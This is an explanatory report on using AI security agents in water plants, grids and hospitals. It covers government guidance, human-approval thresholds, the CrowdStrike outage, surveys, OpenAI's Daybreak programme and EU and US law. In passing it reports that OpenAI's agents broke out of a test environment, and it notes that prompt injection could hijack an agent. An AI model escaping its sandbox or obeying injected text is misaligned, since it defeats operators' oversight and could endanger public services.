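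Plants also make changes more slowly than offices do. Operators use a formal management of change process, in which engineers check that a proposed change will work, safety specialists look for new hazards and operations staff judge what it will interrupt. Someone backs up the whole system before and after the change. The April document applies this process to security policies too. A security agent that wrote and installed its own blocking rule would skip these checks, but an agent could trigger a rule that staff had already reviewed.

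### Where AI fits in the Purdue model

Engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which arranges them by distance from the physical process. The agencies use it to show where different kinds of AI typically run. The water-plant examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | Equipment | At a water plant | AI the agencies describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and devices that act on the process | Chlorine sensor, pump | None on the devices, but their data can train models |
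| 1 | Local controllers | Controller that sets the chlorine dose | Small pretrained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operators' screens for the treatment line | Models that detect early signs of faulty equipment and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Database of past measurements | Models that predict maintenance needs and advise operators |
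| 4–5 | Business networks | Email, billing, the SOC | Language models and agents for business processes, threat detection and autonomous defence |

The table describes common practice and possible uses, so it doesn't forbid a language model at Level 2. In their firmest limit on language models, CISA and its partner agencies write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent plausible but false information.

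The agencies mention autonomous defence once, as an example of what systems in the business networks do "for both OT and IT systems". This could mean that software in the office network protects the plant by acting within the office, for example by isolating an infected laptop before an attacker can use it to reach a controller. It could also mean that the software may act on computers in the plant, but that reading fits the rest of the advice less well, because the agencies' access rules would leave the software with no permanent connection to the plant.

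The levels are also less separate than they appear in the table. The agencies note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. A controller that sends readings straight to its maker's cloud service bypasses every level in between and any monitoring the operator has placed there.

### Rules for access, approval and switching off

CISA and its partners advise operators to "limit active control" of OT by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay, but they do not prohibit it. A small model at Level 1 that keeps a process in a safe state would be of little use if it had to wait for a person. The agencies even discuss AI that updates a controller's program, and they want such a system to have points where a person can step in, based on safety limits, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state. They also warn that its errors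 can escalate before operators notice them, which is a reason not to rely on a human on the loop, who only watches. AI that only gives advice is easier to manage, because its recommendations can go through the plant's existing process for approving changes.

The agencies prefer to have the OT network push data out, so that the AI has no lasting access back in. A plant might copy its logs and sensor readings to a staging server and let the agent read them there. A data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, can enforce this however badly the model behaves. An attacker who took over the agent, perhaps through prompt injection, could then read the copies and make the agent give bad advice, but couldn't use it to send a command to a pump.

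A one-way link also makes the agent a worse investigator, because it can search only what the plant has chosen to send, while a triage agent in an office can refine its searches as it learns more. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, agents often dismissed real attacks when their searches found nothing, and a plant with sparse logs would produce many empty searches. Sending out more data would help, but the agencies warn that attackers can use a central store of plant data to plan a more precise attack. Network diagrams and descriptions of control logic are especially sensitive because they remain useful for a long time.

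An AI system's decisions should be logged under a different identity from those of users and ordinary machines. Many plants would struggle to follow this rule because operators often share accounts and many controllers don't check who is sending a command. The April document strongly recommends a jump host, a well-protected computer through which all remote users must enter the OT network. If an agent has to enter the network, the jump host is a practical place to record its identity.

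Operators should also set thresholds at which the plant stops using AI and returns to conventional automation or manual work. The agencies give no figures, but an operator might, for example, replace a security agent with fixed alert rules if the agent fails to report for ten minutes or raises more than a set number of false alarms in a week. Manual work is an option only if staff can still do it, and the agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose that skill. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what they can see and hear.

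Finally, the agencies tell operators to negotiate contracts that let them turn AI features on and off. They also advise operators to ask whether a product can work without constant access to the internet or the vendor's cloud, and to require the vendor to disclose any sign that the AI may give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Microsoft Defender's automatic containment does not fully give operators that on/off control, because turning the whole feature off requires a support case. A plant should therefore decide which machines to exempt before it installs Defender on its engineers' computers.

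### A suspect workstation at a water plant

Suppose a water company runs a security agent in its office network, and the agent reads data that the plant pushes out. At 2 a.m. the data show that an engineering workstation, a computer engineers use to program controllers, has contacted the controller that doses chlorine. The plant had no maintenance scheduled, and the workstation had started an unfamiliar program an hour earlier.

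The cause could be an intruder, or an engineer called out to fix a fault. According to the April publication, attackers often use the programming tools already in a plant, so their activity can look like normal work. *AI-backed campaign targeting vulnerable Siemens S7 devices, CISA and FBI warn* (Jones, 2026) reports that hackers disguised scripts as legitimate software in attacks on several industries, including energy and water. An agent that judged the program by its name might therefore be wrong.

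The detailed examples in the December paper are about predicting equipment failures, and the April paper doesn't cover AI agents in a case like this. Much of the table below is therefore inference, including placing the workstation at the supervisory levels.

| Where | The agent may read | It may recommend | It may do by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office network (Levels 4–5) | Office logs and copies of plant data (stated) | Which threats to deal with first (stated) | Isolate an office laptop or suspend an office account (inferred from "autonomous defence") |
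| Supervisory levels (2–3) | Copies of the workstation's activity records (inferred from the advice to monitor it and push data out) | That the operator disconnect the workstation (inferred) | Nothing by default; at most, one disconnection that the plant has tested and approved in advance (inferred) |
| Controllers and field devices (0–1) | Copies of network traffic and sensor readings (stated), without scanning the controllers (inferred from the warning about old equipment) | That staff compare the controller's program with a backup (inferred) | Nothing (inferred from the limits on active control and safety decisions) |

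In the office network, the agent can check whether someone has logged in to the engineer's email account from an unusual place. If so, it could suspend the account. This should not affect a plant that follows the April guidance, which advises against connecting the systems that manage office and OT accounts. If those systems are connected, the suspension might lock the engineer out of the workstation during an emergency. The April guidance also calls for emergency "break-glass" accounts, so that security controls can't keep staff out when they urgently need access.

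At the supervisory levels, the agent's main job is to give the operator on duty the evidence. CISA and its co-authors want each plant's incident plan to define when and where to disconnect systems and to name who may do it. In one of their examples, a compromised engineering workstation is already disconnected, and they say the owner might choose to keep the plant running because the impact would be minimal. In the water plant, someone still has to disconnect the workstation, but controllers normally keep running their programs without one. Before disconnecting it, the operator should be sure that nobody uses it to display alarms.

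Automatic disconnection is easiest to justify here, because the threshold rule for containment requires less certainty for less disruptive actions. Security software on the workstation could cut its network connection without giving the office agent a way into the plant. The April guidance accepts such software on engineering workstations, though not on most older equipment below them, and tells operators to "carefully scope blocking capabilities" so that the software doesn't interfere with safety or normal work.

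The agencies also tell operators to compare the number of false alarms they expect with the number of real events. If the company has ten engineering workstations and the detector wrongly flags each one on 1 per cent of days, it will raise about 37 false alarms a year (10 × 365 × 0.01). If a real infection occurs once every five years, only about one alarm in 180 is real. An operator can probably tolerate 37 unnecessary phone calls a year, but 37 unnecessary disconnections would be harder to accept, especially if one interrupted an engineer loading a program onto a controller.

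Disconnecting the workstation doesn't undo a change that an attacker has already made to the chlorine controller. Staff can compare the controller's program with a trusted backup, using engineering software that the April guidance advises plants to keep licensed and on site. They should also test the water by hand, because an attacker who changed the program might also have changed the controller's readings. Staff should decide whether to stop the dosing or close the plant, because that is a safety decision.

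The April paper suggests that when a compromise is detected on a safety network, shutting down in time can limit the damage to financial loss. That reasoning is less convincing for a water plant, where a long shutdown could leave a hospital without water if the tanks hold only a few hours' supply.

### Missing standards and unclear explanations

The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are written broadly, with office IT in mind, and that operators have to judge for themselves how well they apply to a plant. They also say that AI systems may fail to meet the strict safety standards that OT requires. This is probably partly because developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same alarm could produce different advice on different nights. Engineers also can't test a model that reads free text under every condition it should handle, as they can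 with a simple device that stops a pump when a tank is full.

CISA and its partners want people to be able to understand and audit an AI system's decisions, but they call it an "open question" whether current techniques for explaining models are adequate for OT. That uncertainty weakens the rule about keeping a human in the loop, because an operator who can't assess the agent's reasons may simply accept its recommendation. An agent could partly avoid the problem by presenting evidence the operator can check, such as the time of the connection and the name of the new program, much as the university's triage agent did with its screenshots.

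The agencies don't say how much active control is too much, or how well an AI system must perform to stay in use. Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and other cybersecurity companies contributed to the advice, as did the oil company BP. Security vendors have an interest in loose rules on automated defence, although the advice on contracts and off switches does little to favour them.

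The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has begun to work on some of these gaps. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a planned guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The first example it lists is an AI agent that responds to cyber incidents autonomously, within guardrails that people have tested and verified. It also lists the sector's need for fail-safe operation and deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same result).

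A language model may not meet the second need by itself, but fixed software around it could. The model could decide when to request a disconnection, and ordinary code could check the request against a short list of actions the plant allows. The note sets no requirements yet. NIST uses it to ask operators for examples of how they use AI and where existing guidance falls short.

NIST is also revising its main guide to OT security. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), published in January, proposed new or expanded guidance on AI. NIST released a draft in September and took comments until 30 November. The draft's announcement, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), lists water systems and zero trust among the main additions, but not AI.

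### Cutting the plant off from other networks

In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published advice on separating vital OT from all other networks during a crisis. ASD's ACSC's *CI Fortify* (2026) ("CI" stands for critical infrastructure) covers both the OT and the systems it depends on. The aim is to keep essential services running while the rest of the network is under attack or down. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems*, state-sponsored attackers are already targeting infrastructure to spy and to prepare for later attacks.

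ASD's ACSC tells operators to develop these plans and test them. Testing is more important when a plant uses a security agent, because isolation would also cut off data to an agent in the office network or the cloud. The plant would then need local monitoring and people who could interpret it. The April paper similarly recommends that each part of an OT network depend as little as possible on outside networks.

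Letting an agent start a full isolation by itself would be unwise. According to the April publication, cutting OT off aggressively can disrupt critical processes and may cause a safety incident. It recommends that security teams agree with operators which functions can continue without outside connections, and for how long. In some cases, it suggests starting with "soft segmentation", a carefully defined boundary within the network.

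Many water systems have more basic work to do. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports attacks on hundreds of them in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, and had default passwords or none. They were also not separated from the rest of the network, so their owners would have to separate them before putting a security agent on the office side.

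## What operators of essential services delegate in practice

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare services. CrowdStrike had sent the update out automatically, with no AI agent involved, and customers' settings for delaying new versions of the software did not apply to it. Those customers had given a security product the power to stop their computers, probably without thinking of it as a decision about autonomy.

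Surveys and announcements from 2026 suggest that most operators of essential services let AI find problems and propose fixes but want a person to approve any action that follows. The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from companies that sell the tools.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each computer it protects. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company updates the sensor by releasing new versions of the software and, between releases, sending out small files that describe attackers' behaviour. These files contain configuration data rather than code and are separate from Falcon's AI models.

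The faulty file relied on a template with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Earlier files had the same mismatch but did no harm, because their 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, and the sensor never had to read a value for it. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a specific value in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read the missing value, went past the end of its data and crashed. Windows crashed with it, because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. That part loads early when a computer starts, so a restarted machine could crash again before it received a corrected file.

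CrowdStrike had tested the template, but all 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field. The program that checked each new file assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. The faulty update passed every automatic check, as did some of the incorrect patches in DARPA's contest.

Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banking and healthcare among the services the outages affected. A hospital that cannot open patient records, or an airline that cannot start its check-in computers, has much the same problem whether an attacker or a security tool caused it. About 99 per cent of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outages began.

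CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* says customers could already run a sensor version one or two releases old. That did not protect them, because the fault came in a content file. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that CrowdStrike had not put these files through the same internal tests and reviews as its software.

CrowdStrike now releases new content to a small group of computers first, then to larger groups, with time between releases to look for trouble and withdraw the file. Customers can also choose where and when they receive it. A hospital group with 5,000 computers could install new content on 50 of them first. If someone noticed a similar fault in time, it would crash 50 computers instead of 5,000, but the other 4,950 would wait longer for protection against a new attack.

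The same precaution makes sense for security agents, because a vendor can replace an agent's model or instructions for every customer at once. A worse model might start isolating healthy computers without crashing anything. CrowdStrike's staged checks look for sudden rises in false alarms as well as crashes, and the false alarms may be the more useful warning for an agent. Operators buying an agent should ask whether they can hold back a new model until they have tried it on a few machines.

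### Surveys of detecting, recommending and acting

Few surveys separate AI that recommends actions from AI that takes them. Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations* includes one that does, which asked security professionals about the "level of AI autonomy in your SOC today". Darktrace sells security software that can act by itself.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| AI can act independently, including some remediation | 14% |
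| AI can act with human approval | 70% |
| AI only recommends | 13% |
| AI plays no role in decisions | 2% |
| Not sure | 1% |

The respondents work in security generally, so the figures may not hold for power companies or hospitals. They also had to give one answer for a whole SOC. A team that lets software block known malicious addresses, but requires approval before the software isolates a server, could reasonably choose either of the first two answers.

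The 14 per cent figure may also be too low, because some users of Microsoft Defender may not think of its automatic containment as AI acting independently. The 70 per cent figure does not measure how carefully people review what they approve, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

In Darktrace's survey, 74 per cent of respondents said they were limiting AI's autonomy until its explanations improved. Yet 89 per cent said they already had good visibility into its reasoning. Perhaps many can follow the explanations but do not trust them enough to let the AI act without their approval.

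For industrial systems, the most relevant survey comes from Takepoint Research. Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, which both sell OT security products, sponsored it alongside the trade publication Industrial Cyber. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 87.7 per cent of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT security, but only 7.9 per cent had deployed it for several functions. The larger figure includes plants that only hope to try AI next year, and neither figure shows whether the AI can make changes to industrial systems.

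The survey form, hosted by Industrial Cyber, includes a question on whether an organisation has "deployed or formally evaluated" AI that acts "without step-by-step human instruction". A plant that tested an agent and rejected it would therefore fall in the same group as one that lets an agent act every day, unless the answer choices separate them.

Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) found that 87 per cent of respondents expected AI to improve their cybersecurity, while 41 per cent named cybersecurity concerns as a top obstacle to adopting it. These findings are compatible, because an agent that helps to find intruders is also another program that an intruder could take over. The report also found that 44 per cent had little or no cooperation between the staff who run office computers and those who run OT. This may matter more for approval, because an analyst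 who has never spoken to the plant's operators is poorly placed to judge what a disconnection would stop.

Managers may not know how much their staff delegate. According to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), which covers all sectors, 79 per cent of SOCs use AI tools but only 36 per cent have built them into a defined workflow. Where SOCs use AI tools without such a workflow, analysts presumably decide for themselves what to delegate.

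Operators' confidence is a poor guide to their ability to detect attacks. *Oil and Gas Operators Are Confident They Can Detect a Cyberattack* (2026), a survey for Tosi of 100 operational technology (OT) decision-makers at American oil and gas companies, found that 87 per cent were confident of detecting a breach within 24 hours, but only 16 per cent had the OT monitoring to support that confidence. An agent would not close this gap by itself, because it cannot investigate activity that nobody records.

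### Who approves actions in named deployments

St. Luke's University Health Network, an American hospital group, is the clearest named example of an essential service letting AI act. It uses Microsoft's phishing agent, which closes reports without a person approving each one. Wrongly closing a report could help an attacker, but it does not disconnect a ward's computers.

Ukraine has announced a much larger deployment. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (2026) reports that OpenAI will give the country's cybersecurity officials access to its cyber models to help protect critical infrastructure. On 23 September, Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, said the planned uses include triage, incident response, listing the systems in use, analysing code and confirming suspected flaws.

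"Incident response" could mean anything from summarising logs to disconnecting a substation's computer. Kushneruk gave an example closer to the first, in which AI can help people more quickly find what matters among thousands of log entries. He said the aim was not to replace defenders, which suggests people will keep the decisions. However, the plan does not specify who would approve a disconnection, and it is too early for results.

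In the summer of 2026, staff at American water systems had to respond to attacks that had already compromised equipment. In Plymouth, Minnesota, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. They disconnected the devices from the cellular network and ran the equipment manually until they resolved the breach. In Michigan, attackers reached nine systems. A state spokesman told Michigan Public that local operators had dealt with the problems and that all the systems kept running safely (*FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*, 2026).

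An agent with the right access could have disconnected Plymouth's controllers faster, but people would still have had to run 14 lift stations by hand afterwards. Before automating the disconnection, a utility should therefore check that enough people can reach the equipment at any hour when the agent might act.

Darktrace's *Three ways AI secures operational technology* describes an industrial system that customers can let act alone or only after human confirmation, with separate settings for individual devices, types of device or parts of the network. This is better than one setting for a whole plant, but the paper doesn't show which settings customers choose.

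Public evidence is weakest for power and transport. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met American power companies in July to discuss defending the grid with AI, but this shows interest, not use. It also reports that Ukraine's trains kept running after a cyberattack on the railway in 2025, but does not credit AI. Operators have good reason to keep their defences private, so the lack of named examples does not prove that they delegate little.

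### Daybreak for Frontline Defenders

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help defenders with few resources use its cybersecurity models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) prioritises water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and other organisations with limited security resources. The programme starts in the United States.

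The money comes as credit for OpenAI's own products, along with training and technical support, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. OpenAI wants recipients to use the credit within six months. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying does not guarantee funding or access to a model. Public bodies have another route, since OpenAI approves every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, the standard level of access, at half price, according to its *Expanding AI access US government*. A utility that comes to depend on the tools will need a budget for them once its credits run out.

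OpenAI says the tools can review old code, analyse suspicious activity, find and confirm flaws, rank them, and develop and test fixes. The list does not include isolating computers or operating equipment. Most of these tasks resemble what Codex Security does and are most useful to organisations that have code to repair. A small water utility typically buys its controllers and cannot rewrite their software, so it may gain more from a review of its settings, which could reveal a controller that anyone can reach from the internet.

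OpenAI's *Daybreak* states that people "review consequential changes and independently verify deployed fixes". It does not define "consequential", so a utility would have to do that itself. The government advice to grade actions by impact and reversibility is a reasonable starting point.

A model may make some of the smaller decisions. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) strongly encourages Daybreak customers who use Codex to turn off full access and use "auto-review", in which another check assesses actions that need elevated permissions and can block those with a significant risk of destruction. Claude Code's auto mode is similar. OpenAI also advises customers to keep the work in a sandbox, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to add human oversight for higher-risk tasks.

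That advice matters because models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment, as OpenAI acknowledges. Its agents had broken out of a test environment a few weeks earlier. A water company following the advice would give the agent copies of its code, settings and logs, but no connection to the pumps.

Reported use so far is limited. After the summer's attacks, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, plus access and technical help. It says that teams used this support to review code and settings, confirm findings, develop patches and check fixes while water service continued. It does not name any utilities or say how many flaws the teams fixed. SamSearch's *OpenAI Provides $1M Cybersecurity Support to Michigan's Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports an offer of $1 million in credits to Michigan, which does not establish that the credits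 were used.

OpenAI publishes much better figures for open-source software. Patch the Planet had produced 661 patches across 65 projects, and maintainers had accepted 458 of them (69 per cent), though some of the others may still be awaiting review. Similar figures for utilities, including how many fixes they installed and how many interrupted a service, would show whether Daybreak helps them. Participants in OpenAI's second meeting for utilities together serve more than half of the American population, but as Help Net Security observes, that number measures only attendance.

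A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) may produce better evidence. MS-ISAC shares threat information and helps thousands of public bodies respond to attacks. Its parent, the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, will test how OpenAI's tools can help state and local governments find, rank and repair flaws, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). Participants will get training and direct assistance along with access to the tools. OpenAI has not disclosed how many will take part in the first group.

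### Too few people to watch the network or the agent

One argument for giving small utilities more automation is that they lack staff. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes operators that have long lacked the money, people and time to improve their defences. In a 2024 survey cited by StateScoop, 80 per cent of local government respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Some offices have one person handling both security and general computing.

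A week has 168 hours, and four people working 40 hours each cover 160 of them, with no allowance for illness, holidays or other work. Most of the local governments in the survey therefore could not keep even one security employee on duty at all times.

*AI Guardrails #4*, by West Yost, an engineering firm that works with water utilities, argues that even imperfect AI analysis, used thoughtfully, might be better than what many smaller utilities have now, since they have no security operations center. The argument is persuasive for an agent that reads logs and sends warnings. If nobody was reading the logs before, an agent that catches half of the intrusions is an improvement, as long as its false alarms do not take up the only employee's day.

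Bimonte (2026) argues in *From manual response to machine-speed defense* that protecting essential public services depends mainly on closing the gap between detecting a threat and stopping it. Agents that stop threats also need supervision. In *Assume Autonomy*, Ferguson (2026) urges security leaders to rethink authority and oversight before machines make decisions too quickly for people to control.

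WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, gives utilities similarly cautious advice. *CISA and Partners Release Guidance for Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (Snow, 2026) advises them to emphasise least privilege, segmented networks and continuous monitoring, and to oversee any agent carefully. A small utility can restrict an agent's access once and check it occasionally, but continuous monitoring is much harder because it requires the staff whose shortage made the agent attractive.

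Staff shortages also change the threshold for automatic containment, F / (F + D), where F is the harm of a mistaken containment and D is the extra harm from waiting for approval. If nobody can approve containment until morning, D rises, but F may rise too, because nobody will notice and reverse a mistake before then. The dollar figures below are illustrative.

| | Office laptop | Computer that shows alarms to a plant's night operator |
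|---|---|---|
| F with security staff on duty | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| D with security staff on duty | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Threshold for acting at once | 10% | 50% |
| F with no security staff until morning | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| D with no security staff until morning | 99,000 | 30,000 |
| Threshold for acting at once | 1% | 75% |

A utility with no night security staff should set a lower threshold than a large company for automatically isolating the laptop, because nobody uses it overnight and a mistaken isolation does no more harm than before. It should set a higher one for the alarm computer, because the plant operator needs the alarms all night. The laptop's threshold should still stay above 1 per cent, since most isolations at that level would be mistaken and one employee would have to reconnect laptops every morning.

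For the alarm computer, the agent could phone the plant's night operator, who may know nothing about malware but knows whether the plant can manage without the screen. Utilities could also share an outside team to supervise their agents. The Daybreak programme includes services that OpenAI's partners run, and MS-ISAC already supports many small organisations. An outside analyst would still need to know whom to call at each plant and which machines to ask about before disconnecting them.

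More money would help with both problems. After attacks on water systems in at least seven states, the industry's association, AWWA (2026), asked Congress for the support that utilities "have long needed" to invest in cybersecurity. In the meantime, some protection requires little supervision. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) argues that industrial operators often cannot install a patch within three days but can control how much of their equipment is exposed to the internet. Taking a controller off the public internet still needs planning, since staff may use that connection to reach a remote pump, but afterwards the protection doesn't depend on someone being available overnight to approve actions.

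## Legal duties when AI defends critical infrastructure

The government advice on AI agents and on AI in industrial plants is voluntary, but operators of essential services have legal duties. In the European Union, the strictest rules of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, usually don't apply to a tool used only for cybersecurity. The operator must still manage the tool's risks under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. American grid operators must follow security standards that mostly predate AI agents but control access to grid computers and changes to them.

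These laws mostly require the operator to keep control of its systems and to show how it did so. None of them has a general rule that a person must approve each action an agent takes.

### Safety components and the cybersecurity exclusion

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI meant to serve as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Hospitals are not on that list, although separate rules can make AI in a medical device high-risk.

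In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* clarified the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The second test can cover a system that at first seems unrelated to safety, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out.

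Recital 55, part of the AI Act's introductory text, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A security agent whose failure could injure people may fit both the article's definition and the recital's exclusion. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override an article.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, favour excluding cybersecurity components from the high-risk class. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft distinguishes them from "safety components" and covers only systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. The draft also limits this high-risk class to operators that their government has designated as "critical entities" under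 another EU law. The same product could therefore be high-risk at a large water company with that designation but not at a smaller one without it.

Operators cannot rely fully on the draft. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) says its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also predates the July amendment. The EU's explanation of that amendment lists several functions that do not count as safety functions, such as user assistance and performance optimisation, but cybersecurity is not among them.

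The amendment also delays the duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. If a vendor has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities that use such older systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply, McCann FitzGerald notes. Vendors of AI agents may replace the underlying language model several times a year, and it is unclear whether that counts as a significant design change.

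### Three tools at a water company

Suppose a government has designated a water company as a critical entity, and the company is considering three security tools. The ratings below are a reading of the law and the draft guidelines, not official decisions.

| Tool | High-risk? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sorter that reads security logs and closes or escalates alerts | No | Whether it also analyses data from the plant's equipment |
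| Agent that isolates office computers | Probably not | Whether the plant depends on any of those computers |
| Agent that can also change control settings, such as the chlorine dose | Probably | Whether stopping an attacker in this way is "solely" cybersecurity |

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* places one example, a system much like the alert sorter, outside the high-risk class. That system monitors a power grid's communication networks, alerts security staff and runs separately from the systems that control the grid. An alert sorter that closes alerts by itself does more, but its purpose is still cybersecurity.

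The answer is less clear if the sorter also looks for unusual readings from pumps or power lines. One draft example treats anomaly detection in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns. Another does not treat similar detection as high-risk when a human operator checks the results. A system could fit both examples if an operator checks an anomaly and then decides whether to shut something down.

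The second tool acts on computers instead of only sending alerts, so the grid example does not cover it. The exclusion in Recital 55 depends on a tool's purpose rather than whether it acts, which suggests that isolating office laptops is excluded. The case for exclusion is weaker if the agent can also isolate the computer that shows alarms to the plant's night operator, because a mistake there could endanger people. Exempting that computer from automatic isolation would reduce both the legal doubt and the physical risk.

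The third tool might detect that an intruder has raised the chlorine dose and reset it to a safe level. Its purpose would then be to protect people from harm, even if the vendor sells it as a security product, and a wrong setting could make the water unsafe. "Solely for cybersecurity" is hard to defend as a description of software that sets how much chlorine goes into drinking water, although a court might accept the vendor's argument that the tool only reverses an attacker's changes. The AI Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to be of little use to systems that directly protect infrastructure.

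A utility might also build the third tool from a general-purpose agent. According to DLA Piper (2026), the draft guidelines effectively presume that a broadly marketed system has high-risk uses unless its provider clearly excludes them throughout its documentation. If the water company connects the agent to the chlorine controller despite such an exclusion, Article 25 of the Act can make the company the provider. It would then have a manufacturer's duties, including testing and technical documentation, which few water companies could easily meet.

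### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. These overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Analysts often showed this bias in Bono's phishing trial.

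The required oversight depends on the system's risk, autonomy and setting. Article 14 does not generally require approval before each action, so a human on the loop may be enough for some systems. But a stop button on the chlorine agent would do little good if the wrong dose reached customers before anyone pressed it. The provider would probably need to add an approval step, or dose limits that the agent could not change.

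Under Article 26, a company using a high-risk system must assign oversight of it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A utility with only one security employee could find this hard to do at night. The company must also keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them.

One duty applies to all three tools. Under the amended Article 4, companies that provide or use AI must take measures to help their staff understand it, though they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For the alert sorter, that could include teaching analysts that a high accuracy figure can hide missed attacks.

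### NIS2 and the duties of managers

The EU's NIS2 directive covers most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water. Its duties apply whether an operator uses an AI agent, fixed rules or human analysts. Each EU country writes the directive into its own law, so details vary. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes changes to NIS2 that the European Commission had proposed but that were not yet law in August.

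Article 21 requires proportionate measures to manage cybersecurity risk, including incident handling, backups, access control and checks on suppliers. Before turning on the office agent, the water company should therefore know what the vendor can change remotely and how staff would keep working if the agent isolated the wrong computer. Article 21 is also a reason to consider automation, because the company's incident handling may be inadequate if staff routinely take all night to respond to attacks.

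Article 20 requires a company's top management to approve these measures, oversee them and take training. Countries must ensure that managers can be held liable if the company breaches Article 21. A board therefore cannot leave decisions about automatic containment to the SOC alone. For the most important organisations, which NIS2 calls "essential entities", the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As a last resort, authorities can seek to ban a chief executive temporarily from managing the organisation.

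A company must also report significant incidents. Article 23 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, in most cases, a final report within another month. The definition of an incident includes any event that compromises the availability of a service, even if there was no attacker. If the water company's agent wrongly disconnected several computers and interrupted the supply, the company might have to report its own security tool's mistake, and it would need logs good enough to explain that mistake within three days.

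### Access, patching and change control on the American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the high-voltage grid and larger power plants. In the United States they become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards do not cover water utilities or most local power lines.

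Almost all the standards predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it, according to an opinion article from Energy Central. Their general rules still restrict an agent that makes changes, for example by patching a flaw it finds in a control centre's server at 2 a.m.

An agent first needs access to the systems it will defend. Under CIP-004-7, a grid company must authorise access to its more important systems according to need, review it regularly and revoke it when the need ends. The standard is written for human users, who must also complete training and a background check. An agent can do neither, so the company has to decide whose authority the agent acts under. Giving the agent a separate account with a named owner would at least make its actions traceable.

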